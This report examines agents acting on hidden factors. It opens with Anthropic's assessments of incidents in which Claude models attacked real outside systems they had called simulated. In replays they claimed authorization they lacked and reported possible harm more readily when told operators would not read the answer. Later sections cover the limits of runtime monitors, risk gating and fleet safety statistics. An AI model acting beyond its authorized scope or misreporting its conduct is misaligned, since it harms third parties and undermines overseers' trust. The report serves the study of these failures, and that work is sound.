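- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target. It had already tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work.

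In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. In their written reasoning, the models had kept describing the real systems as simulated, which seemed to follow from their instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, revised that judgment. It faults the models for biased reasoning, which favored interpretations that let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models wrote.

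One reason for the change was a comparison between Mythos 5 and separate copies of the same model. The researchers showed the copies each reply Mythos 5 had received from its tools, without the rest of the run, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies took 79 percent of the replies as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 percent that way. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

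The gap is probably larger than the bias alone would produce. The copies were asked a direct question and had not read the false statement about internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 some reason to doubt what it saw, but the reason should have weakened as evidence accumulated. If the statement had left a 1 in 1,000 chance that the connection was real, and each sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent signs would raise that chance to about 69 percent.

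The research model's output raised a harder possibility, that the model was inside a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would produce the same replies as the real internet, so no evidence could rule it out. An agent in that position needs an action that is acceptable whether the internet is real or a replica. Stopping was such an action, since the only harm would have been a failed exercise.

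Mythos 5's own estimates also implied that it should stop. During a replay, the researchers asked how likely it was that its target was a real outside system. It answered 5 percent, then lowered that to 1 or 2 percent at most when they asked why it was going ahead. With the payoffs used earlier, where proceeding gains 1 or loses 1,000, an agent should stop at any probability above 0.1 percent.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

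The researchers used resampling to find out what would have stopped the models. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just received, and let it continue many times. A language model then graded whether each continuation took the harmful course. The table combines results for two of the models. The first two figures for Mythos 5 come from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package.

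| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
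| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead as often as before. Only the outright statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays. This is the case in which an agent observes a factor but disregards it, so more evidence of the same kind would not have helped.

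Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It had not established that it had permission. In 75 percent of replays, it answered that it was authorized, but when the researchers asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that it was not. Most of the remaining 23 percent in the table involved only reading pages or data.

The effect of an instruction also faded quickly. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but in only 40 percent when three of its own steps came after it, although the reminder was still in the text.

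The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July report, but when the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Giving it an acceptable fallback had more effect than the evidence had. In a different replay, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

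Replays have weaknesses as evidence. They begin with the model's earlier steps already in the text, which may encourage it to continue what it was doing. In longer replays, another model also has to make up the tool outputs. Comparisons between versions of the same replay are more reliable than any single percentage.

The same research gives a reason to doubt the explanation Crane got from his agent, since it shows that a model's account of its own conduct can depend on who the model is told will read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to one question, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

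### Newer models and a separate British test

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going beyond its stated limits, and ran it from the beginning with several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The rate was much lower for the newer Claude Opus 5 (31 percent) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33 percent), but it was lower still for the older Opus 4.6 (21 percent) and Opus 4.7 (22 percent), so the results don't show a steady improvement from one generation to the next.

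These percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. In the incidents that conclusion was wrong, so the exercise failed to reproduce their most important feature.

Such behavior also occurred without a false statement about internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits and affected real people or organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic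 and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognize a test.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic examining its own models. The company agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an initial eight weeks, but METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on that risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

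### Do agents ask for what they lack?

In incidents, people discover only after the damage is done that the agent should have asked for more information. Researchers can study the same failure safely by removing necessary details from a task and checking whether the agent asks for them.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle missing information, using SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It measured separately whether an agent detects that something is missing, whether it asks a question aimed at the gap, and whether it uses the answer. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

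A coding agent that can't tell ambiguous instructions from clear ones can ask fewer needless questions only by missing more necessary ones. The driving agent faces a similar tradeoff with a hazard it can't see. But the coding agent often has the evidence it needs, because a careful reader can see that an instruction fits several different programs. Better training could therefore reduce both errors.

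Agents also have to choose what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 700 incomplete software tasks in which the agent could ask a simulated user one round of questions before starting work. It estimates the importance of each kind of information by its Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding that information, taken over every order in which the agent might receive the different kinds.

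Suppose an agent solves 20 percent of tasks with neither the error message nor a description of the correct behavior, 30 percent with only the message, 40 percent with only the description, and 70 percent with both. The message adds 10 points without the description and 30 points with it, so its value is the average, 20 points. The description's value, calculated the same way, is 30 points. The study also considers whether users can answer the agent's questions, since asking about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know it. By Crane's account, his team could not have answered a question about the token.

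A related benchmark, *SLR-Eval* (2026), tests whether agents can find and repair deficiencies in a software specification itself. In all of these studies, a failure means some lost work, so they don't show whether an agent asks more readily before an action it can't undo, which is the question the PocketOS deletion raises.

Developers have a commercial reason to discourage questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. For the one it released, it penalized unnecessary clarifying questions and removed some training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic now regards removing the exercises as a mistake, but has not reported what the penalty did on its own. A model that can't tell a needless question from a necessary one could respond to such a penalty by asking fewer of both.

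### What a wider view would have prevented

Reading one page of documentation would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, if the agent had acted on what it read. But its explanation to Crane also listed rules it had broken, including one against guessing, so it already had some of the relevant text and had not followed it. Asking a person would have been safer.

The attacks by Opus 4.7 are the clearest case for supplying more information. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in every replay. For the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, a working way to stop was at least as important as more information.

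More information would have helped Mythos 5 only if it had included a plain statement that the system was real. Nobody could have told it this at the time, because neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore recommends that testers verify the isolation before each evaluation and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may then treat whatever it reaches as simulated.

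## Tests of monitors that look for signs of a hidden factor

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, replies from the real systems contained evidence that the connection was open. A monitor is a separate check that looks for such evidence while the agent runs. If it finds enough, it raises an alarm or triggers a cautious fallback action, such as stopping. How well a monitor can work depends on how much the hidden factor changes its input.

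### An upper limit on detection

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it raises an alarm, and its detection rate is the share of hazardous cases in which it does. One inequality limits every monitor:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how much the distribution of observations with the hidden factor differs from the distribution without it. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of observations, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The inequality follows because the observations that trigger the alarm are one such set. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) cites the inequality as a known result from statistics.

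The warning light described earlier comes on in 30 percent of hazardous cases and 10 percent of safe ones, so the distance is 0.2. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the light is on reaches the limit exactly. If the designers allow false alarms in only 1 percent of safe cases, the limit on detection is 21 percent. But the best monitor can then raise an alarm in only one in ten of the cases where the light is on, so it detects just 3 percent of hazards. Designers can therefore use the inequality to rule out good performance, but not to guarantee it.

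Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to software for detecting AI-written essays. With a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector can catch at most 6 percent of AI-written essays. If a hidden factor leaves no trace, the distance is zero, and the monitor can do no better than chance. The indistinguishability argument leads to the same conclusion, as does *Distributed Channel Synthesis* (2012) for two identical distributions.

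More observations can increase the distance. Ten independent looks at the warning light raise it from 0.2 to 0.59. But Garland cites a result that when the distance for one sample is δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or about 400 for a distance of 0.05. A car may not have time to collect that many, and successive camera images in the same fog are far from independent.

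Garland also points out that normal cases vary. If we apply this to driving, a monitor for ice may have to keep its false-alarm rate below 1 percent on every harmless road surface. Its detection rate then can't exceed 1 percent plus the distance between ice and the harmless surface that looks most like it.

Active probing, or injecting test signals into a system, doesn't always reveal a hidden factor. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) shows that an attack on a linear system is undetectable if some normal operating condition would produce the same output, and that test signals don't change this. Effects in a linear system add up, so a test signal changes the output by the same amount with or without the attack. Tire grip isn't linear, so braking hard on an empty road can reveal ice that the car would not otherwise detect.

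### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector flags inputs that differ from those in its training data. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use one as half of a robot monitor called FIPER. It works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never change it.
2. Train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs.
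3. During operation, measure the difference between their outputs. It tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations, where the second network never learned to match the first.
4. Add up the differences over the most recent steps, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

Such a detector could catch smoke, glare or an unfamiliar object before the agent acts. It can't catch an ambulance behind a car with no rear sensor, because the view ahead is familiar. It may also flag harmless novelties. An older novelty detector that Römer and colleagues tested flagged 76 percent of successful runs.

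Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a detector can learn to recognize novel inputs from normal examples alone. They call the task learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable as the number of examples grows, for every combination of normal and novel inputs under consideration. They prove that, under mild conditions, the task isn't learnable when normal and novel inputs overlap. In the overlap, flagging fewer normal inputs means missing more novel ones. The best compromise depends on where the novel inputs lie and how common they are, which can't be learned from normal examples.

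Even without overlap, the task can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for common types of neural network, the absence of overlap is enough to make the task learnable only if there are finitely many possible inputs. They find better prospects for learning when novel inputs clearly differ from normal ones, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An extended version, Fang, Li and Liu (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also includes impossibility theorems.

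*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Under this definition, a detector can learn the task if there is a known minimum gap between normal and novel inputs, by accepting anything within that distance of a training example and flagging everything else. The absence of overlap still isn't enough on its own, but it is if the probability densities are also sufficiently smooth. These results help with inputs that look strange, whereas in aliasing the hazardous state looks normal.

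### Residual tests

A residual test compares the predicted result of an action with the measured one. Suppose a car brakes hard and its model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s², but it measures only 3. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the residual is

(6 − 3) / 0.5 = 6 standard deviations

Normally distributed noise would produce a shortfall this large about once in a billion measurements. The car can conclude that something is wrong even if its model doesn't include ice, but it can't tell from this number whether the cause is ice, worn brakes or a faulty sensor.

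With an alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations, the test raises a false alarm on about 1 measurement in 740 and detects this ice 99.9 percent of the time. If the surface lowers the deceleration only to 5.5, the test detects it 2.3 percent of the time.

The alarm may still come too late. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the car needs 33 meters to stop if it can brake at 6 m/s², but 67 meters if ice limits it to 3 m/s². If it starts braking on the ice 40 meters from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s however quickly the alarm sounds, because it is already braking as hard as the ice allows. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² beforehand would not have revealed the problem, since the ice allows that much. A residual appears only when an action depends on the factor that has changed. The alarm can make the car drive more slowly afterwards.

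Residual tests also miss harm that doesn't affect the measured outcome. For example, a car that blocks an ambulance still steers and brakes exactly as its model predicts, so the test detects nothing.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested a residual monitor on simulated robot arms. Five small networks predicted how the arm would move, and the monitor compared their errors, called residuals, with the expected size. The researchers measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one. Adding the residuals to a predictor that already used the task, the elapsed time and the arm's motion raised this figure by 1 percentage point, half the gain they had set in advance as useful. They counted task failures of every kind, so residuals could be more useful for detecting a hidden factor that specifically changes how the arm moves.

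### Cross-checks between sensors

A cross-check compares two measurements of the same quantity. For example, a camera might put the car ahead at 40 meters while radar puts it at 25. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 meter, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 meters, so chance is a very poor explanation for a 15-meter gap. The check can raise an alarm before the agent acts on either reading but, as with the 737 MAX's vanes, it doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

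A cross-check between two sensors can catch a fault or condition that affects one more than the other. It misses anything that neither sensor measures or that distorts both in the same way. Suppose each sensor misses a stopped truck once in 1,000 times. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it once in a million times. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy fog, both miss it about once in 10,000 times, or 100 times as often.

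Wang and colleagues warn about shared causes in software too. Some systems use the same learned model to choose actions and to evaluate them, so one gap in its training data can affect both. A second neural network that uses the same camera may therefore be a poor check on the first.

| Hidden factor | Novelty detector | Residual test | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in front of the camera | Yes, if fog was rare in training | Often only when an unseen object appears | Yes, if radar detects an object that the camera misses |
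| Ice that looks like wet asphalt | No | Yes, once the car brakes hard | Yes, if wheel speed and radar speed differ once the wheels slip |
| Rear camera frozen on an ordinary image | Not from a single image | Yes, once the car moves and the view doesn't change | Yes, if rear radar detects a vehicle |
| Ambulance behind a car with no rear sensor | No | No | No |

The last row assumes that the ambulance hasn't yet affected anything the car can observe, such as the traffic ahead.

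### How well monitors did in tests

FIPER combines its novelty detector with a measure of the robot's uncertainty. The policy generates action sequences partly at random, so FIPER generates many for the same observation and estimates their entropy. The entropy is high if the actions are scattered and low if they fall into a few groups, even if those groups are far apart, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, under conditions that differed from training. In one task they rotated a rope around its axis, which changed how it bent. The table gives averages over all five tasks.

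| When FIPER raises an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals high, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal high, most sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The either-signal rule in the last row catches every failure because it flags almost every run. Of the two rules that require both signals, the stricter one has detection and false-alarm rates that are each 19 points lower, and its alarms come later.

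Römer and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms for the stricter threshold. They set this limit at 1 to 10 percent, but 16 percent of successful runs triggered an alarm, probably because the tests included altered conditions and the proof covers only runs under the same conditions as the calibration data. They don't prove a similar limit on missed failures because they calibrated the monitor only on successful runs, whereas the conformal calibration in the rice-pouring experiment used recorded spills.

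These detection rates may make the monitor look more useful than it is. In many robot tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time can therefore distinguish failures from successes. Li and colleagues compared FIPER with such an alarm, which received no sensor data. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure.

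| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 71.2% | 97.1% | 53.3% |
| Folding a rope | 85.0% | 85.0% | 66.9% |
| Pushing a chair | 96.9% | 100% | Too few runs |

The last column covers only runs still in progress at that point, for which the clock scores 50 percent by construction. FIPER still did better than guessing on the sorting and stacking tasks, but not reliably on the task of pushing the T-shaped object. On a score that gives more credit for early alarms, the clock never significantly beat FIPER. Li and colleagues conclude only that FIPER's accuracy over whole runs can't show that it measures more than time. They don't claim that it measures nothing else.

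A test of 816 new simulated runs confirmed the cause. Letting successful runs end early, with no other change, raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50 to 96.5 percent. In a further test of 1,248 runs, adding camera images to data on the robot's state and actions raised the rate at which a failed run outscored a successful one by only 0.35 percentage points.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitored the internal signals of a robot's policy. On a stove task, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and wrongly flagged 1 of 8 successes. On a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six attempts that went wrong at the second cup but missed all four that went wrong at the first, which ended before the robot reached any situation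 the monitor had learned. The samples are too small to give precise rates, and a warning two seconds before the operator steps in may not come before any harm is done.

### Risk gating

A monitor can also judge each action before the agent takes it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, tested this in a diabetes simulator, where a controller chose insulin doses every three minutes without observing meals or the delayed effects of insulin directly. At each decision, the controller takes these steps:

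1. Summarize the last 24 minutes of glucose readings and doses.
2. For each possible dose, predict the risk ρ of an unsafe glucose level soon afterwards.
3. Estimate the dose's long-term value with five learned estimators. Call the highest estimate Q⁺ and the lowest Q⁻, and combine them as (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.
4. Discard every dose with a predicted risk above 0.25 and choose the one with the highest combined value. If none remains, choose the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

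For example, a dose with estimates from 4 to 10 and a risk of 0.2 gets a combined value of 8.8. A dose with estimates from 8 to 9 and a risk of 0.1 gets 8.9, so the controller chooses the second dose even though its highest estimate is lower.

The researchers tested the controller for 14 days on 10 virtual patients in each age group. The table gives the percentage of time in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) and below it.

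| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: too low | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 71.6 | 11.2 |
| Conventional feedback control (PID) | 80.4 | 9.7 | 66.6 | 20.3 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 77.3 | 2.2 | 65.7 | 13.8 |
| PPO with safety measures | 76.0 | 1.9 | 66.3 | 13.3 |
| Planning on a belief state (POMDP) | 74.4 | 11.6 | 56.9 | 10.0 |

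Risk gating kept glucose in range most often and used about a tenth of the planner's computing time. But adults spent about an hour a day with low glucose under risk gating, compared with 27 minutes under PPO with safety measures. Results also varied widely between patients. The controller had fixed rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of the risk predictor.

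In a simulated navigation task, risk gating had an average safety cost of 37, compared with 110 for PPO, but it also earned a lower reward (5.4, compared with 11.4). Another method had a safety cost of only 6 but a negative reward.

Liu and colleagues report that the predicted risk was on the same side of the 0.25 limit as the actual risk in 98 percent of steps. But they calculated the "actual" risk with the controller's own formula, using the measured next glucose level in place of the predicted one. The result shows that the controller predicts the next reading well, but not that the formula measures danger correctly.

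Risk gating is also subject to the detection limit. If a hazard is present once in 10,000 decisions and leaves no trace, even a perfect predictor would estimate the risk of proceeding at 0.0001, far below the threshold of 0.25. With the payoffs used earlier, where proceeding gains 1 or loses 1,000, the threshold would have to be about 0.001, and the action would still pass.

### What a fallback must satisfy

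An alarm reduces harm only if the response to it is safe in every state that remains possible after the alarm, including those with the hidden factor. Cruise's pull-over failed this requirement because it was dangerous with a person under the car. Disabling MCAS when the 737 MAX's two vanes disagree meets it if the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk, as the glucose controller does, doesn't guarantee this. If the predicted risks are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the controller takes the action with a risk of 0.3, even though that exceeds its limit. The predictor that ranks the actions may also have missed the hidden factor. In the final 48 hours of the test, predicted risk exceeded the limit in 47.6 percent of steps, which suggests the controller often fell back on the action with the lowest predicted risk.

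The agent must also have time to complete the fallback. A two-second warning may be enough to stop a robot arm, but a car traveling at 20 m/s on the icy road needs 6.7 seconds to stop. If the alarm takes another half second, the car travels 10 meters farther. Without a reliable earlier warning, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, even on ice.

A fallback shouldn't depend on the component that may have failed. A car that pulls over because its cameras are unreliable needs another way to check that the shoulder is clear. The fallback also has to stay safe until help arrives. Stopping in a tunnel or withholding insulin for a whole day might not be safe for that long.

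### When false alarms make a monitor useless

A common objection to sensitive monitors is that people learn to ignore them or switch them off, and sometimes they would be right to. If the hazard is present once in 10,000 decisions, a monitor with FIPER's detection rate of 91 percent and false-alarm rate of 35 percent would raise 91 correct alarms and about 350,000 false ones in a million decisions. An agent that stopped at every alarm would avoid losses of 91,000 but give up gains of 350,000. With these payoffs, the monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below about 9 percent.

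The monitor becomes worthwhile if the agent can respond to an alarm by slowing down instead of stopping, assuming that slowing down prevents the accident and gives up only a tenth of the gain from proceeding. The loss from the same false alarms is then 35,000. Designers can therefore reserve stopping for strong evidence and respond to weaker evidence by slowing down or checking another sensor.

If a person has to respond, false alarms do further harm because the person may start ignoring correct alarms too. Suppose people act on every alarm from a monitor that catches 72 percent of hazards. A monitor that catches 91 percent would prevent fewer accidents if people ignored more than 21 percent of its correct alarms. An automatic fallback avoids this problem, but an operator who finds the interruptions intolerable may still disable it.

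The robot tests don't show how soon that would happen, because they measured alarms rather than people's responses. Li and colleagues say that showing whether intervention helps would take a separate controlled study that also measures costs, response errors and delays.

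## What test and operating records can bound

The robot tests of monitors covered at most a few thousand runs, while a fleet in service makes millions of decisions. The fleet's records can show that hidden factors do little harm in total, even if nobody knows what those factors are. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials and on assumptions that the records can't confirm.

### No failures in n trials

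Suppose an agent completes n trials without a failure. If each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a large n, this chance drops to 5 percent when

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 percent, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound. After 1,000 clean test runs the bound is 0.3 percent, 30 times the true rate of a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

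The assumption most likely to fail is that the runs are independent. If all 1,000 runs took place on ten dry days, they count as only ten trials of the weather. The exact bound for ten trials is 26 percent, so the record is compatible with ice on a quarter of all days.

The rule also assumes that someone records every failure. If the log includes only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Tesla, for example, told NHTSA that it had not uniformly identified crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The rule further assumes that future operation will resemble past operation. A software update can introduce new failures, so miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

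### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

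| What the record should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

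The last two rows require more driving because the cars must have enough failures to count. An estimate within 20 percent takes about 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone and would also need simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

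Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million in the first cell of the table. It drove those miles while operating a public taxi service, so they don't refute the argument about testing before release. They also don't complete the calculation, which depends on the number of deaths. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

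For serious injuries and deaths together, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer such crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply 3 crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58. With 3 crashes in n miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 7.75/n, or 0.029 crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury.

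The cities with no serious crashes at all show how much the distance matters.

| City | Miles without a driver | Serious crashes | Upper bound per million miles (3/n) | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as 100 percent reductions. In Atlanta, though, the benchmark predicts only about two serious crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

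Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the comparison. Some of the analysis's choices count against Waymo. For instance, the human figures for serious crashes aren't corrected for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Other limitations could favor Waymo. It marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time, and the human benchmarks leave out freeways.

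A good average can hide a specific hazard. Suppose one hidden factor causes a serious crash every 100 million miles. Over the distance in Waymo's record, it would cause about 3 crashes on average, so it could account for every serious crash there while the fleet remained 95 percent safer than human drivers. Improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

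Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in the same month that those figures end. The recall followed several reports of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall is consistent with the record, because a car can enter many construction sites before it seriously injures anyone.

### How often something new turns up

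Engineers can also learn from events that caused no harm. Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into types. Some types occur hundreds of times, but 60 of the events are the only ones of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

60 / 2,000 = 3 percent

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives an intuitive reason why this works. If we remove each event from the log in turn, its type will be missing from the other 1,999 in exactly 60 cases, so 3 percent of the events would have been new to a log of all the others. If the fleet logs an unusual event every 10,000 miles, it should meet a new type about every 333,000 miles.

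The main assumption is that the events are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a city with snow will meet new types more often than an estimate from its Phoenix log would suggest. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so most new types could be harmless or one in ten could be deadly.

Software testers use similar estimates. *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing tools for automated driving, describes a framework called "Software Testing As Species Discovery". The framework estimates the risk that remains after a series of automated tests, much as a biologist might estimate how many species a survey has missed.

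The estimate can miss hidden factors because engineers can sort events into types only by what the log records. If the log has no field for an approaching ambulance, an event in which the car blocked one might be filed under "driver behind sounded horn", a type with 200 other entries, and would be counted as familiar. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 events each involved a different unrecorded factor, and engineers filed all of them under common types. With the right fields, the log would have 100 one-off events and the estimate would be 5 percent. Without those fields the estimate is 3 percent, and more driving under the same conditions would not correct the omission.

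The Good-Turing method estimates the chance of a new label, not a new state. Because of aliasing in the log, it counts two different states with the same label as one. Coarser labels can lower the estimate to zero without making surprises on the road any less common. If the engineers merged all their types into 20 broad categories, for example, probably none would contain just one event.

Some events are never logged. If the software saves a recording only when it detects something unexpected, there will be no record of the car failing to yield to an ambulance behind it that the software didn't notice. The 3 percent is a share of logged events, so it can't include such failures.

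### Many hazards, each very rare

Engineers usually fix a newly discovered hazard and continue driving. Whether this makes a fleet much safer depends on how the risk is distributed across kinds of hazard. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, and the second faces 100,000 kinds that are each a thousand times rarer. Both fleets then drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix everything they find. The table adds the Good-Turing estimate for each fleet.

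| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds discovered | practically all | about 1% |
| Good-Turing estimate at the end of the test | about 0% | about 99% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | very long | 1.01 million miles |

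In the second case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs make the fleet only 1 percent safer, because nearly all the risk comes from many hazards that each contribute little. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" when he applied the term to real roads, and the second column is an extreme case. In principle, a developer could use the share of one-off events in its log to tell which column its fleet resembles, though the problem of missing fields still applies. Real repairs may also cover many kinds of surprise at once. For example, a car that learns to slow down for any object it can't identify doesn't need a separate fix for each object.

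Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives two reasons for doubting that repairs will be enough. First, many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then go on when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A training set may contain many people, poles and stop signs without capturing that difference. Second, retraining can fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that this failed because unwanted behavior is hard to remove from systems trained to turn sensor data directly into driving commands.

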